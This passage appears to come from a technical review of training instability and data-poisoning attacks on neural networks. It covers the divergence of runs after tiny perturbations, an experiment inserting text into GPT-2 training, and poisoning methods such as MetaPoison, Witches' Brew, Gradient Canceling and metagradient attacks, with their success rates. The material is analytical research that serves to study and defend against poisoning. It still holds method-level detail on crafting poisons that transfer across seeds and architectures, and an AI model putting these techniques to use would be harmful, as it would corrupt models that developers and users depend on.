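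Reordering hidden units did not lower the barriers. A better matching algorithm might lower them, but the networks' internal outputs also differed more when the barriers were higher, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Networks without a barrier still had somewhat different internal outputs, so a zero barrier doesn't guarantee that two networks agree about any particular image.

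Summers and Dinneen had found that sensitivity declined much more slowly. When they kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the random choices vary, the final accuracies were almost as spread out as when the choices varied from the start. The two results are compatible, because in their experiment this noise continued for the rest of training, and they never measured barriers. The first steps may largely determine which basin a network ends up in, while later noise still determines many individual answers.

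Training was more stable with a shallower, wider network of similar size. A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its maximum, also improved stability. When Kwok and colleagues combined the two changes, raising warm-up from 2% to 20% of training, the barriers shrank further but did not disappear at initialisation. The Adam optimiser made training less stable. Kwok and colleagues report in the main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they report the opposite for both.

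### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-100 dataset and then fine-tuned it (continued training it) on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the last pretraining checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of 0.00.

More pretraining did not always help, though. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one sentence supports another, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. The billion-parameter language model OLMo also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining overfits a model to its original data and makes it brittle, but they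 did not test this. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

### Why the linear theory stops working

The linear form of the error recursion gives two predictions that these experiments can test. If some multiplier stays above 1, the gap should grow exponentially. A perturbation a thousand times larger should also leave a gap a thousand times larger, because the recursion is linear.

In the ResNet-20 runs, both the distance and the barrier grew more slowly than an exponential, and the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. The pattern is even clearer in the fine-tuned ResNet-50. The copies ended 39.4 apart after a perturbation of size 0.00001 at the start of fine-tuning and 40.4 apart after one of size 0.01, so making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance by 2.5%.

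A plausible explanation is that the gap between two runs grows very fast at first, reaches a size at which the linear approximation fails, and then grows at a rate that hardly depends on how it began. The accuracy gap between the first two networks of Summers and Dinneen fits this explanation: it was 0.2 points after one pass, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three, and had almost vanished by the end. The exponential formula is an upper limit, so slower growth doesn't contradict it, but it is useless for predicting the final distance. The recursion can explain why two runs separate, but it can't predict where either of them ends up.

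The final distance also doesn't always predict the barrier well. The two were closely related in the small image classifiers, where barriers rose roughly exponentially with distance, but they had little or no correlation in the fine-tuned BERT models.

### From a change in the data to a change in the weights

All of these experiments perturb weights, whereas an adversary who poisons data can only change examples. A changed example becomes a change in the weights after one training step. By the error recursion, replacing an example $z$ with $z'$ in a batch of $b$ makes the weights of the two runs differ by $\eta/b$ times the difference between the two examples' gradients. If $z'$ never came up again, this would be exactly the experiment of Kwok and colleagues, with that difference in weights as the perturbation. With Adam, the altered gradient also enters the optimiser's running averages.

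A poisoned example is usually seen more than once during training. In 25,000 steps with batches of 128, the ResNet-20 passes over the 50,000 images 64 times. Its most sensitive period, the first 125 steps, covers 16,000 images, or 32% of the dataset. A single altered image has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in that period, and with a budget of 500 altered images, about 160 will. Since a one-bit change is enough to separate two runs, almost any early alteration should be enough too.

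In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested a change of data directly by training 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. One version was unaltered. The other three each had a different text in one of the 256 rows of the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The replacement contained 194 tokens (words or pieces of words) of prose about a real person, prose about an invented one, or random characters. Runs with the same seed had bit-identical weights up to step 199.

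By the end of training, an altered run was an average distance of 235 from its unaltered counterpart, which is 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. The barrier between the altered and unaltered runs was 0.148, or 3% of the barrier between runs with different seeds. Neither percentage is an entirely fair comparison, because runs with different seeds order their hidden units differently, which inflates the distance between them, and the barrier between them is near the top of the range that the loss can take. Even so, the altered runs seem to have moved a long way within one basin. This is expected from Kwok and colleagues' results, because step 200 is 2% of the way through training, past the most sensitive period.

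The content of the text had almost no effect on the distance, which differed by no more than 2% between random characters and fluent prose at every checkpoint. The models did learn from the text at first. Fifty steps after the replacement, a model that had seen one of the prose passages predicted it better than a model that had seen the other, by about 0.04 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss). By the last step, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this difference. Over the same period, the distance from the twin grew from 1.4 to about 237. The distance between weights was therefore a poor measure of how much a model retained from the text in this experiment.

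These distances also show the early burst of growth, with a roughly sixfold increase between steps 249 and 299. By step 5,049 the distance had grown 25-fold, and it barely changed after that. If the early rate had continued, the distance would have grown by a factor of more than $10^{75}$ by step 5,049. The experiment covers one row, shown once, in one small model. An adversary could repeat the text many times, or place it near the end of training so that later training has less time to erase its effect.

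Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, made a far larger change by training two copies of a network on separate halves of a dataset. They held the random choices fixed, so any divergence had to come from the data. Barriers appeared in almost every architecture except networks with one hidden layer. Lower learning rates and larger batches reduced the barriers somewhat. Together with the GPT-2 runs, this suggests that the amount of changed data affects whether networks end in different basins, but the two studies differ in too many ways to locate a threshold.

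The effect of one training example is harder to measure when the runs being compared use different random seeds. *f-INE* (2025) reports that estimates of an example's influence vary between runs that differ only in their random choices. It therefore measures influence by comparing the distributions of outcomes with and without the example.

### How steadily the weights respond to the data

A trained network might change a lot, but predictably, when its training data change. Engstrom and colleagues wanted training to be predictable in this sense because they use metagradients, the derivatives of a trained model's performance with respect to its training data. On standard training setups, their metagradients were often infinite or unhelpful for choosing better data.

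To find setups that behave better, Engstrom and colleagues devised a test called empirical metasmoothness. They pick 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a random direction $v$ in which to change all their pixels. Then they train a ResNet-9 three times: on the original images, on images moved a small distance $h$ along $v$, and on images moved $2h$. Let $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$ be the trained weights. For each weight $i$, the test asks whether the second change of the data moved it in the same direction as the first:

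$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\; \mathrm{sign}\big(\theta_{h,i} - \theta_{0,i}\big)\; \mathrm{sign}\big(\theta_{2h,i} - \theta_{h,i}\big), \qquad d_i = \big|\theta_{2h,i} - \theta_{0,i}\big|$$

Each weight contributes $+1$ if it kept moving in the same direction and $-1$ if it reversed, and weights with a larger net change count for more. Suppose a network has two weights, one that goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.3 and another that goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.6. Their net changes are 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is $(0.3 - 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5$.

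The score ranges from −1, when every weight reverses direction, to 1, when every weight moves steadily in one direction. If the three runs were unrelated, so that each weight took three independent random values, the score would be around 0 because the positive and negative contributions would cancel on average.

Standard training was not metasmooth. Width and batch size affected metasmoothness, and wider networks scored higher. It was also crucial to place batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network, before the nonlinear functions instead of after them, and to scale down the network's final output. The most metasmooth setups had nearly the best accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss on single test images as the training images changed in two directions. The surfaces were jagged for setups with low scores and much smoother for those with high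 scores. Following metagradients did more damage in setups with higher scores, so a smoother response to data can make a model easier to poison.

The weights can move a long way even when the score is high, because the formula uses only the direction of each movement and its share of the total. In the two-valley example, let the average $a$ rise from −0.000001 to 0.000001 and then to 0.000003. The trained weight first jumps from one valley to the other, from about −1 to about +1, and then increases by a further millionth. Both movements are upwards, so the score is a perfect 1. Such a coincidence is less likely with many weights, but metasmoothness still measures whether metagradients will be useful and is a poor substitute for a bound on the effect of poisoning.

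### When the set of solutions is stable but the run is not

Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, avoid following a training run at all. A neural network usually has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well. They therefore ask how the whole set of solutions $S(x)$ moves when the training inputs $x$ change. Their central property is a local bound of the form

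$$S(x') \cap U \subset S(x) + \kappa\,\|x - x'\|\,\mathbb{B}$$

where $U$ is a neighbourhood of a known solution, $\mathbb{B}$ is the ball of radius 1, and the inputs $x$ and $x'$ are both close to the original ones. It means that every nearby solution for the changed data is within $\kappa\|x - x'\|$ of some solution for the old data. The constant $\kappa$ plays the part of a slope.

One of their examples is a network with two weights that predicts $w_1 w_2 x$, trained on the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. Any weights whose product is 2 fit perfectly, so the solutions form a curve. If the inputs shrink to 0.8 and 1.6, the curve shifts to weights whose product is 2.5. A network with weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ is then about 0.2 away from the nearest solution. Influence functions, an older method, use the inverse of the Hessian to predict a single new solution. Here the Hessian has no inverse,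 because the loss is flat along the curve, but the set-valued method still works.

Wang and colleagues proved the bound, one layer at a time, for fully connected networks with ReLU activations. The proof assumes that the network can fit its training data exactly and that a certain matrix of second derivatives has full rank. They also used the approach to predict new weights for a larger network, a ResNet-56, without retraining it. After they perturbed one of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the loss on that image was 0.0041 with the old weights and 0.000019 with the predicted weights.

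The theorem doesn't show that training is stable, though it has been taken as a sign that it is. In the two-valley example, the poisoned number shifts each valley by about a millionth, so the set of solutions hardly moves, but the run ends in the other valley. A guarantee about nearby solutions is much more valuable when training restarts from the old weights and stays close to them than when it starts from scratch.

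A very small change to a training run's starting point can change the solution it reaches. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) analyses a model with four weights and finds that training can meet the conditions for a riddled basin. In such a basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome, so no perturbation is small enough to guarantee that the outcome stays the same. It is not known whether large networks have such basins, because the analysis is intractable for them.

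### Changed predictions behind an unchanged loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, counted how many of a language model's answers changed after a small perturbation, which the barriers and distances measured in earlier studies don't show. They trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps, perturbed the weights by 0.00001 at various checkpoints, and continued training the original and perturbed copies on the same batches. When they perturbed the weights at step 2,000, the two copies had almost the same loss 200 steps later, but their most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases, and 16.2% of their answers on multiple-choice benchmarks differed. In one sample of 200 questions, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

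From step 4,000, the same perturbation had little effect. In other seeds, the sensitive checkpoint came at step 1,500 or 3,500, so training could still be sensitive well after it began. The learning rate explains much of this pattern. Across ten checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the later difference between the copies' updates, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. Perturbing Adam's running averages had about as large an effect as perturbing the weights, so two runs with the same weights are not necessarily equivalent. In an OLMo model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the copies disagreed on only 2.3% of next tokens, but about a third of the texts they generated differed, since one changed token can alter everything after it.

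The table sets out what each study changed and measured.

| Study | Change | Weights | Individual predictions | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | One bit of one starting weight | – | 10.6% of test images differ | Accuracy varies by 0.21 points |
| Kwok and colleagues | From one weight to all of them | Distance and barrier | Similarity of internal outputs only | ResNet accuracy stays at 88–90% |
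| Speck and Shepard | One row of training text | 44% of the distance between seeds | Loss on the inserted passage | Training loss differs by about 0.0015 at the last step |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights at step 2,000, by 0.00001 | 39–40% relative distance after 1,000 steps | About 27% of top tokens differ after 1,000 steps | Loss differs by at most 0.06 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Pixels of 1,000 images | Direction of movement over three runs | Loss on single test images | Accuracy of each setup |
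| Wang and colleagues | Training inputs | Movement of nearby solutions | – | Loss on the changed examples |

Predictions can change while average loss stays almost the same, because many of the changed predictions were nearly tied. If a model gives two tokens almost equal probability, a tiny shift reverses their order and hardly affects the loss. Some answers also change from wrong to right while others change from right to wrong, and these changes cancel out in the overall accuracy.

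### Random changes and chosen ones

None of the perturbations in these tests was designed to do harm. The 1,000 images in the metasmoothness test have 3,072,000 pixel values in total, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Typically, only about 1/1,750 of a random change's length lies along the most damaging direction, while a chosen change of the same size could lie entirely along it. Kwok and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they perturbed a network's weights. Late in training, perturbations along a batch gradient caused higher barriers than random ones of equal size. Data act on the weights through gradients, so these more harmful perturbations are also more relevant to changes in the training data.

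For the same reason, stable accuracy under random changes is not evidence of stable accuracy under attack. Random trials give only a lower bound on the worst-case change in accuracy, and the bound is often very weak. On CIFAR-10, flipping a bit changes accuracy by a fifth of a point, while the metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues lowered it by 14 points.

They also can't show whether an adversary could control which predictions change. Suppose each random alteration of the data has a one-in-ten chance of changing the model's answer about a particular photograph. An adversary who knows the seed and can train the model 22 times then has a 90% chance of finding an alteration that works. However, many photographs are so easy that every run classifies them correctly, and the search would fail on those.

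If an adversary doesn't know the seed, an alteration that worked in trial runs would probably have an unrelated effect in the real one, because a new seed changes how small differences grow. Instability is then mostly noise to the adversary, and a reliable attack has to push the weights in a direction that has the same effect under almost any seed.

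## Attacks that optimise the data through the training run

Attackers usually use gradient descent, the same method that trains the network, to find a poison that works under almost any random seed. They treat each pixel of a poisoned image as an adjustable number and calculate how changing it would affect the trained model.

### A problem with two levels

The attacker's optimisation problem contains the developer's:

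$$\max_{D_p}\; J\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_\theta\, L(D_c \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples, $L$ the training loss and $J$ the harm. The developer looks for the weights with the lowest training loss, and the attacker looks for poisoned examples that make those weights as harmful as possible. Researchers call this a bilevel problem.

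The one-weight network is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the attacker controls the label $c$ of the example with input 2 and wants the prediction for input 1 to be as low as possible. That prediction equals the weight, and the average loss is lowest at $\theta^* = (1 + 2c)/5$. Lowering $c$ by 1 lowers the weight by 0.4, so the attacker picks the lowest permitted label, −2, and the weight ends at −0.6.

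Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to follow the training run. Let $a(t)$ be the derivative of the final harm with respect to the weights at step $t$. For plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

$$a(T) = \nabla J(\theta(T)), \qquad a(t) = \big(I - \eta H(t)\big)\, a(t+1)$$

and the calculation runs backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, the computer also multiplies $a(t+1)$ by the derivative of that step's update with respect to the poisoned examples. The sum of these products is the metagradient, which gives the effect of every poisoned pixel on the final harm.

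One obstacle is the memory needed to compute gradients through a training run. Automatic differentiation, the standard technique, would have to store the intermediate results of every operation in every training step. According to Engstrom and colleagues, doing this naively takes terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits.

The other obstacle is instability. The backward calculation multiplies by the same matrices, $I - \eta H(t)$, that make small errors grow, so a run that magnifies errors also has enormous gradients. In the two-valley example with $a = 0.000001$, the derivative of the weight with respect to $a$ is in the hundreds of thousands around step 145, as the weight leaves the ridge. By step 250 the weight has settled in its valley and the derivative is only 0.5. Lowering $a$ by 0.000002 moves the final weight from about +1 to about −1, but an attacker relying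 on that derivative would expect a shift of only a millionth. The derivative is correct, but it applies only to changes too small to send the run into the other valley.

According to *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), Muñoz-González and colleagues made an early attempt in 2017 by differentiating through 60 to 200 training steps, had little success with deep networks, and concluded that these resist poisoning better than other models. Lu, Kamath and Yu later ran that attack on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, with poison making up 3% of the training data, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). The attack took 2,153 hours and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

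### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues made the problem manageable by differentiating through only two training steps. Starting from partly trained weights $\theta_0$, they take two ordinary steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned data and then adjust the poison to lower the attacker's loss at the new weights:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1), \qquad D_p \leftarrow D_p - \beta\, \nabla_{D_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

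The attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network gives the target image the label that the attacker wants.

In the one-weight network, the derivative of the weight with respect to the label $c$ is $0.4\,(1 - 0.75^T)$ after $T$ steps, which approaches 0.4 as $T$ grows. Looking only two steps ahead gives 0.175, less than half that value, but the sign is right, and the attacker mainly needs to know which way to move the label. With millions of weights, a short look ahead can also get the direction wrong. Huang and colleagues accept this risk partly because numerical errors build up with every extra step. They also argue that an exact gradient for one run would produce a poison that works only on that run.

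They guard against this overfitting with an ensemble of 24 networks at different stages of training, from new to nearly finished. Each adjustment to the poison uses the average over all 24, and each network that finishes its schedule restarts from new random weights. Poisons made with a single network were ineffective. Restarting the ensemble's networks from the same initial weights each time lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%. The number of steps mattered less. One step was too few, but two to nine worked about equally well.

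The attack leaves labels unchanged and changes each pixel by at most 8/255, plus a slight shift of colour. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues poisoned pictures of dogs to make networks classify a chosen bird as a dog, and pictures of frogs to make them classify a chosen plane as a frog. For each pair of classes, they attacked ten targets and trained six new networks per target, each with its own seed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 40–90% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the classes and the architecture. An older method, which makes poisoned images resemble the target in the internal outputs of a pretrained network, never succeeded when training started from scratch.

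Two training steps on the poisoned data rarely changed the target's classification. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues optimised the poison and lowered the attacker's loss after two steps from about 9 to about 4, but the target is misclassified only when that loss is below 0. Networks trained on the poison for a full run still misclassified the target. Each encounter with the poison shifts the weights slightly, and these shifts add up over the run.

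### Imitating a mislabelled target

If the attacker could add the target image itself to the training data with the wrong label, training would do the rest. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter other images so that their gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) built an attack on this idea in *Witches' Brew*. They take one network already trained on clean data, hold its weights $\theta$ fixed, and minimise

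$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{target}}, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta),\; \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta)\Big)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th poisoned image and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label that the attacker wants. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. No training step appears in this formula, so there is no run to differentiate, and the attacker needs only the poisoned images and not the rest of the dataset.

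Geiping and colleagues proved a theorem about why this can work. If the gradient of the whole training loss keeps a positive cosine with the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the learning rate is small enough, every ordinary training step also lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive value, training approaches a point where the attacker's loss has zero gradient. The theorem needs this alignment at all the weights that training passes through, but the attack creates it at only one set of weights. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the average alignment did stay positive throughout training. In a clean one, it started positive but turned negative, so training then worked against the attacker.

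On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the attack by Geiping and colleagues succeeded in 90% of trials on newly initialised ResNet-18 networks, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. They calculate that MetaPoison needs as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes over the training data, and that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 days on one GPU. Their own attack took less than four hours. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned, at up to 8/255 per pixel, it fooled a ResNet-18 trained from scratch 80% of the time.

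The poison can still overfit to details of the attacker's set-up. In one test, it worked every time on networks trained on unaltered images, but only 32.5% of the time when the developer randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the images, as most developers do. Applying the same random changes while crafting the poison raised the success rate to 91.25%. Success also depends on the network's architecture. With a limit of 8/255, poison made on a ResNet-18 worked on other ResNet-18 networks in 45% of cases but on VGG11 networks in only 8%. Crafting the poison on an ensemble that included VGG11 raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

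### Working backwards from a minimum

Both attacks are much better at changing one prediction than at lowering overall accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu adapted MetaPoison to reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and with 3% poison the loss was 2.05 points. Their own attack of 2022 does not look ahead through training steps. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the data change slightly, the minimum must move so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

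$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dz} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial z}$$

for a change in any poisoned value $z$. In the one-weight network, the average curvature is 2.5 and the mixed derivative for the label is −1, so the formula gives 0.4, the exact answer. In the two-valley example it gives 0.5, the same misleading number as the full metagradient after a long run, because it describes how a valley shifts and not which valley training enters. In a real network the Hessian may also have no inverse, as with the flat curve of solutions in the last section.

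Lu and colleagues solve the corresponding linear equations approximately instead of computing the inverse, and they train a second network to produce all the poisoned images at once. The attack took 162 hours and lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%.

That drop is small compared with what an attacker could achieve by editing the weights directly. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the poisoned data moved the weights by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct edit that moved them by only 50% lowered it by 24.78 points. The attack might have been weak, or there might be weights that no poisoned data can produce. To find out, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first chose bad weights $w$ by editing a clean network, then looked for data that would make training stop at $w$ (*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning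 Attacks*).

Training can stop at $w$ only if the average gradient is zero. Let $g_c(w)$ be the average gradient on the clean data, $g_p(w)$ the average on the poison, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned examples per clean example. The condition is

$$g_c(w) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w) = 0$$

The Gradient Canceling attack adjusts the poisoned images to make the left side as short as possible. The weights $w$ stay fixed, so the attack involves no training.

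### How much poison it takes to reach given weights

The same condition limits what poison can do. In logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the margin of an example is $m = y\, w^\top x$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The margin is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and large if the model is confident. The inner product of $w$ with the example's gradient is $-m/(1 + e^m)$. This quantity grows without bound for badly misclassified examples, but it never falls below about −0.278, the value at $m \approx 1.28$.

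Bad weights misclassify the clean data, so the clean examples push the weights away from $w$, and the poison has to push back. Each poisoned example can contribute at most 0.278. Taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with $w$ therefore gives

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w,\, g_c(w)\rangle}{0.278},\; 0\right\}$$

Below this share of poison, no dataset can make $w$ a stationary point. For linear classifiers the threshold is exact if the attacker may use inputs of any size, because any share above it is enough in theory. Lu and colleagues checked this on a small two-dimensional problem, where Gradient Canceling cut accuracy from 100% to 0% once the share of poison reached the threshold. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Its gradients are unbounded in both directions, so any positive share of poison can produce any weights.

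A model can be vulnerable even if the threshold for one set of weights is high, because an attacker who only wants errors can choose other weights with a lower threshold. Suppose that under some weights every clean example has a margin of −2. The inner product is then 1.76 and the threshold is 6.3, so the attacker needs more than six poisoned examples for each clean one. If the weights shrink to a twentieth of their size, every margin becomes −0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.19, but the model still gets every example wrong.

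For neural networks the bound is necessary but not sufficient, and it weakens with more classes. With ten classes, 1.10 replaces 0.278, so the threshold is about a quarter as high. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class figure in their experiments because it predicted the results better. For the bad ResNet-18 weights they chose on CIFAR-10, the two-class figure is 1.29, but the proven threshold is about 0.33.

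Even that is 33 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, yet the attack did most of its damage with far fewer. The edited weights that the attacker was aiming for were 21.69 points less accurate than the clean network. Retraining with three poisoned images per 100 clean ones lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, with ten by 16.40, and with 129 by 19.98. With three, the attacker provably could not reach the target weights, but the loss in accuracy was still almost two-thirds as large as theirs. The threshold therefore helps explain why an attack misses its target weights, but it is much less useful for bounding the harm.

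Much of this damage also depended on letting Gradient Canceling give pixels values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the range of the clean data, the damage to a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with 3% poison fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points.

### Replaying the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues returned to the original plan of differentiating through the entire run, and solved the memory problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. The backward calculation needs the weights at every step in reverse order. Storing them all takes too much space, but training for 100 steps from the stored weights at step 500 recovers the weights at step 600. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments, stores only the weights at the start of each, and divides each segment in the same way when the calculation reaches it.

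For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k \log_k T$ states and doing the work of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, plus the differentiation itself. With 1,024 steps, that is about 20 stored states and 11 runs for $k = 2$, or 64 states and 3 runs for $k = 32$. The result is exact, and the method works for models with billions of weights. Training must be fully deterministic, because a replay that differed by one bit could drift away from the original run.

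Exact gradients did not solve the instability, so Engstrom and colleagues modified the training procedure until the weights responded steadily enough to changes in the data. They measured this steadiness with a metric called metasmoothness. One change was to replace max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging.

They split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and let the attacker replace 1,000 of the training images (2.5%). The poisoned images start as the originals. In each round, they train a new network from random weights on a newly shuffled dataset, compute the metagradient of the validation loss, and move every poisoned pixel a small step in the direction that raises this loss. Changing the seeds has a similar effect to MetaPoison's ensemble, because only changes that help the attack under many seeds can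 accumulate.

Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. This 14-point drop is more than five times the percentage of images that were poisoned. Engstrom and colleagues note that it had been hard for earlier attacks to lower accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data poisoned. When they ran Gradient Canceling under the same limits, accuracy dropped by less than one point.

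The table compares attacks on overall accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Tested by | Poison | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison, adapted | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 3% added | 2.05 points |
| Inverse Hessian | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 3% added | 5.54 points |
| Gradient matching, adapted from *Witches' Brew* | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 3% added | 6.01 points |
| Gradient Canceling | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 3% added | 13.73 points |
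| Gradient Canceling | Engstrom and colleagues | 2.5% replaced, valid pixels only | Under 1 point |
| Metagradient | Engstrom and colleagues | 2.5% replaced, valid pixels only | 14 points |

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two results for Gradient Canceling to the limit on pixel values. This probably explains much of it, but the same limit only halved the damage on handwritten digits. The two teams also used different networks and training procedures, and one added images while the other replaced them.

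The metagradient attack has few other restrictions. The poisoned images need not look like the originals, and the attacker also optimises the labels, which can be mixtures such as 60% cat and 40% truck. An ordinary dataset with one class per image could not contain such labels, and a person looking through the images would probably notice something odd. The result is a lower bound on the harm an attacker can do by replacing up to 2.5% of the training data, and it does not directly apply to changes of up to 8/255.

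A real attacker also cannot force a developer to use a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore inserted the finished poison into the training data of a standard network without their modifications. Its accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the poison kept most of its effect.

### Which targets are hard to poison

The success of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target. In the 900 attacks by Xu and colleagues on photographs of planes, the attack succeeded in every trial for some targets and in hardly any for others. They suspected that images that are easy to classify are hard to poison. To test this, they trained 100 clean networks with different starting weights for 40 epochs (passes over the data) and recorded how each network classified each test image after every epoch. An image's ergodic prediction accuracy is the share of these 4,000 classifications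 that are correct, so an image classified correctly 3,000 times scores 0.75.

Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, succeeded 93.83% of the time on images with low scores, but as little as 47.28% of the time for some classes on images with high scores. An average over random targets therefore does not show how often the attack fails on hard targets. Even a 47% success rate is far from safe. The score also does not depend on which wrong label the attacker wants, although some labels are much easier to induce than others.

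Xu and colleagues propose two further measures that take the label into account. One is the poisoning distance. Starting from the clean weights, it asks how large a single gradient step towards the attacker's label must be before the network gives the target that label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the target, $y_p$ the attacker's label, $w_c$ the clean weights and $g$ the gradient of the loss for that label. The other measure applies the reachability threshold of Lu, Kamath and Yu to the weights after this step. A developer can compute both without running an attack and then give extra protection to vulnerable inputs. Neither measure is a certificate, because a high score means only that one route is difficult, and other weights that misclassify the target might take less poison to reach.

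### Does instability help the attacker?

The images that are easiest to poison tend to be those whose classification varies between training runs and between epochs. Unstable training creates such variation, so the correlation is some evidence that instability makes a network easier to attack. This seems plausible, since a tiny change to the data can then produce a very different network. But the correlation doesn't show that instability causes the vulnerability, because an image close to the boundary between two classes would both vary more and take less of a push to misclassify, even if training didn't amplify small changes to the data.

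However, instability appears to make these attacks harder, because it deprives the attacker of useful gradients. Smoother training procedures suffered more when Engstrom and colleagues attacked each of them with its own metagradients. The smaller drop on the standard network, 10.2 points instead of about 14, is weaker evidence because they optimised that poison for a different procedure. It also shows that roughness is a limited defence, since an attacker can optimise the poison on a smoother version of the training procedure and then use it against the original.

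Instability also makes the effect of a given poison vary between seeds, especially when the amount of poison is small. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks with different seeds at each of three levels of poison, all with the same target. With 5% poison, nearly every network misclassified the target. With 0.5%, only some did, and without poison none did. The accuracy curves looked the same at all three levels.

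He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the dependence on the seed in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*. They optimise the poison for the least favourable weights in a small neighbourhood of the poisoned model:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \min_{\|v\| \le \rho}\; J\big(\theta^*(D_p) + v\big)$$

The method favours attacks that succeed throughout a neighbourhood of the weights $\theta^*$ over those that succeed only at $\theta^*$ itself. This reportedly strengthens several kinds of poisoning attack. However, networks with different starting weights usually end up in different basins, well outside any small neighbourhood of one another. The method directly covers small disturbances around one solution, and only retraining can show whether the poison also works in other basins.

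The successful attacks seem to rely on many small pushes in a consistent direction rather than on one disturbance that training magnifies. The strongest evidence is that when Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisoned images together, a random 500 of them worked better than 500 images crafted as a set. An attack that depended on a precise chain of amplification would probably fail if nine-tenths of its poison were removed. The steady alignment of gradients in *Witches' Brew* is also consistent with many small pushes.

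Instability mostly hinders an attacker who does not know the training seed. An attacker who knows the seed can still search by trial and error, which needs no gradients, so a rough optimisation landscape does not prevent it. A certificate for a single fixed seed must rule out both strategies, including data changes that happen to work only on that seed.

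## When the adversary controls every input to training

The attacks so far changed a small share of the dataset, and the developer controlled everything else. An adversary might instead change every example slightly, send new examples at every step, rearrange clean examples, or supply the starting weights.

### Slightly changing every example

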